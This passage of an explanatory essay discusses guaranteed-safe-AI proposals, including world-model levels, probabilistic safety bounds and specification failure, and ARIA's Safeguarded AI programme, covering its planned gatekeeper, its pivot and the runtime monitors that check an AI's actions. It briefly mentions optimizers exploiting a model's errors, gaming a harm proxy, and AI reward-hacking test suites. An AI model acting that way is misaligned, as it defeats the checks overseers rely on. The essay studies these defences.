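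"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics, meaning that it leaves out no behaviour those laws allow. Enclosing the solutions of a differential equation provides one part of that proof. The proof must also show that the equation itself is a sound abstraction of physics, which it is not when it uses soft contact and smoothed friction.

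The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Its first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. ε also has to hold for the policy in question, and an error rate measured on ordinary behaviour is too low if an optimizer has steered the policy towards the model's mistakes.

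Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate prediction is possible. This suggests that good models can exist, but a safety proof may need a better model than an attack does, because it has to cover every course of events and a plan has to predict only one. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be one that people can read and audit.

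Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a persuasive reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions needed for a proof will be easier to justify than those behind testing or monitoring.

Human behaviour is particularly difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both highly accurate and understandable, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This resembles the design that allows any control input within a range, and it has the same drawback. For example, if the set includes a pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, a car may be provably safe only at walking pace.

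The specification can also fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a measurable proxy for harm may work well in normal situations but stop working once a system optimizes against it. A sound verifier doesn't prevent this, because it proves only the condition it is given.

### ARIA's change of plan

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI-based system that would let an autonomous AI act only within limits it had verified against a mathematical world model. The programme aimed to answer three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training AI to meet such a specification would be uncompetitive, and that nobody would use the result.

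The plan also had a political goal. Dalrymple argued that countries would have a reason to cooperate if experts came to believe that gatekeepers could, within 15 years, make advanced AI safe while delivering more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Countries could then agree to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research. The funded work was meant to answer the claim about competitiveness by demonstrating a learned controller with proved safety bounds. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the needed abilities without a dedicated team.

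Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director, writes in the current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says the plan also changed because events had disproved its original assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems that operate behind it, and openly available AI can be run without one.

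The programme now has two parts. The first, which received the £18 million, is an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs that people can audit. The second applies such tools to important systems, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. It has dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, but the first-round projects will run to completion.

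In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple also argues, in terms close to the case for enclosures, that a proof checker is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove that its code is correct in all cases. Proofs about software avoid some of the problems of physical models, since a program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of the programming language, with no truncation error or friction law involved. The cybersecurity projects may therefore show how far AI can speed up proof, but they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a walking robot or a power grid accurately enough.

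Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among the later targets. The thesis acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. It also calls for monitors that compare observations with the mathematical model while a system is running. Such a monitor could detect that a policy has moved outside the conditions the model describes, but it would have to do so early enough for a backup controller to take over.
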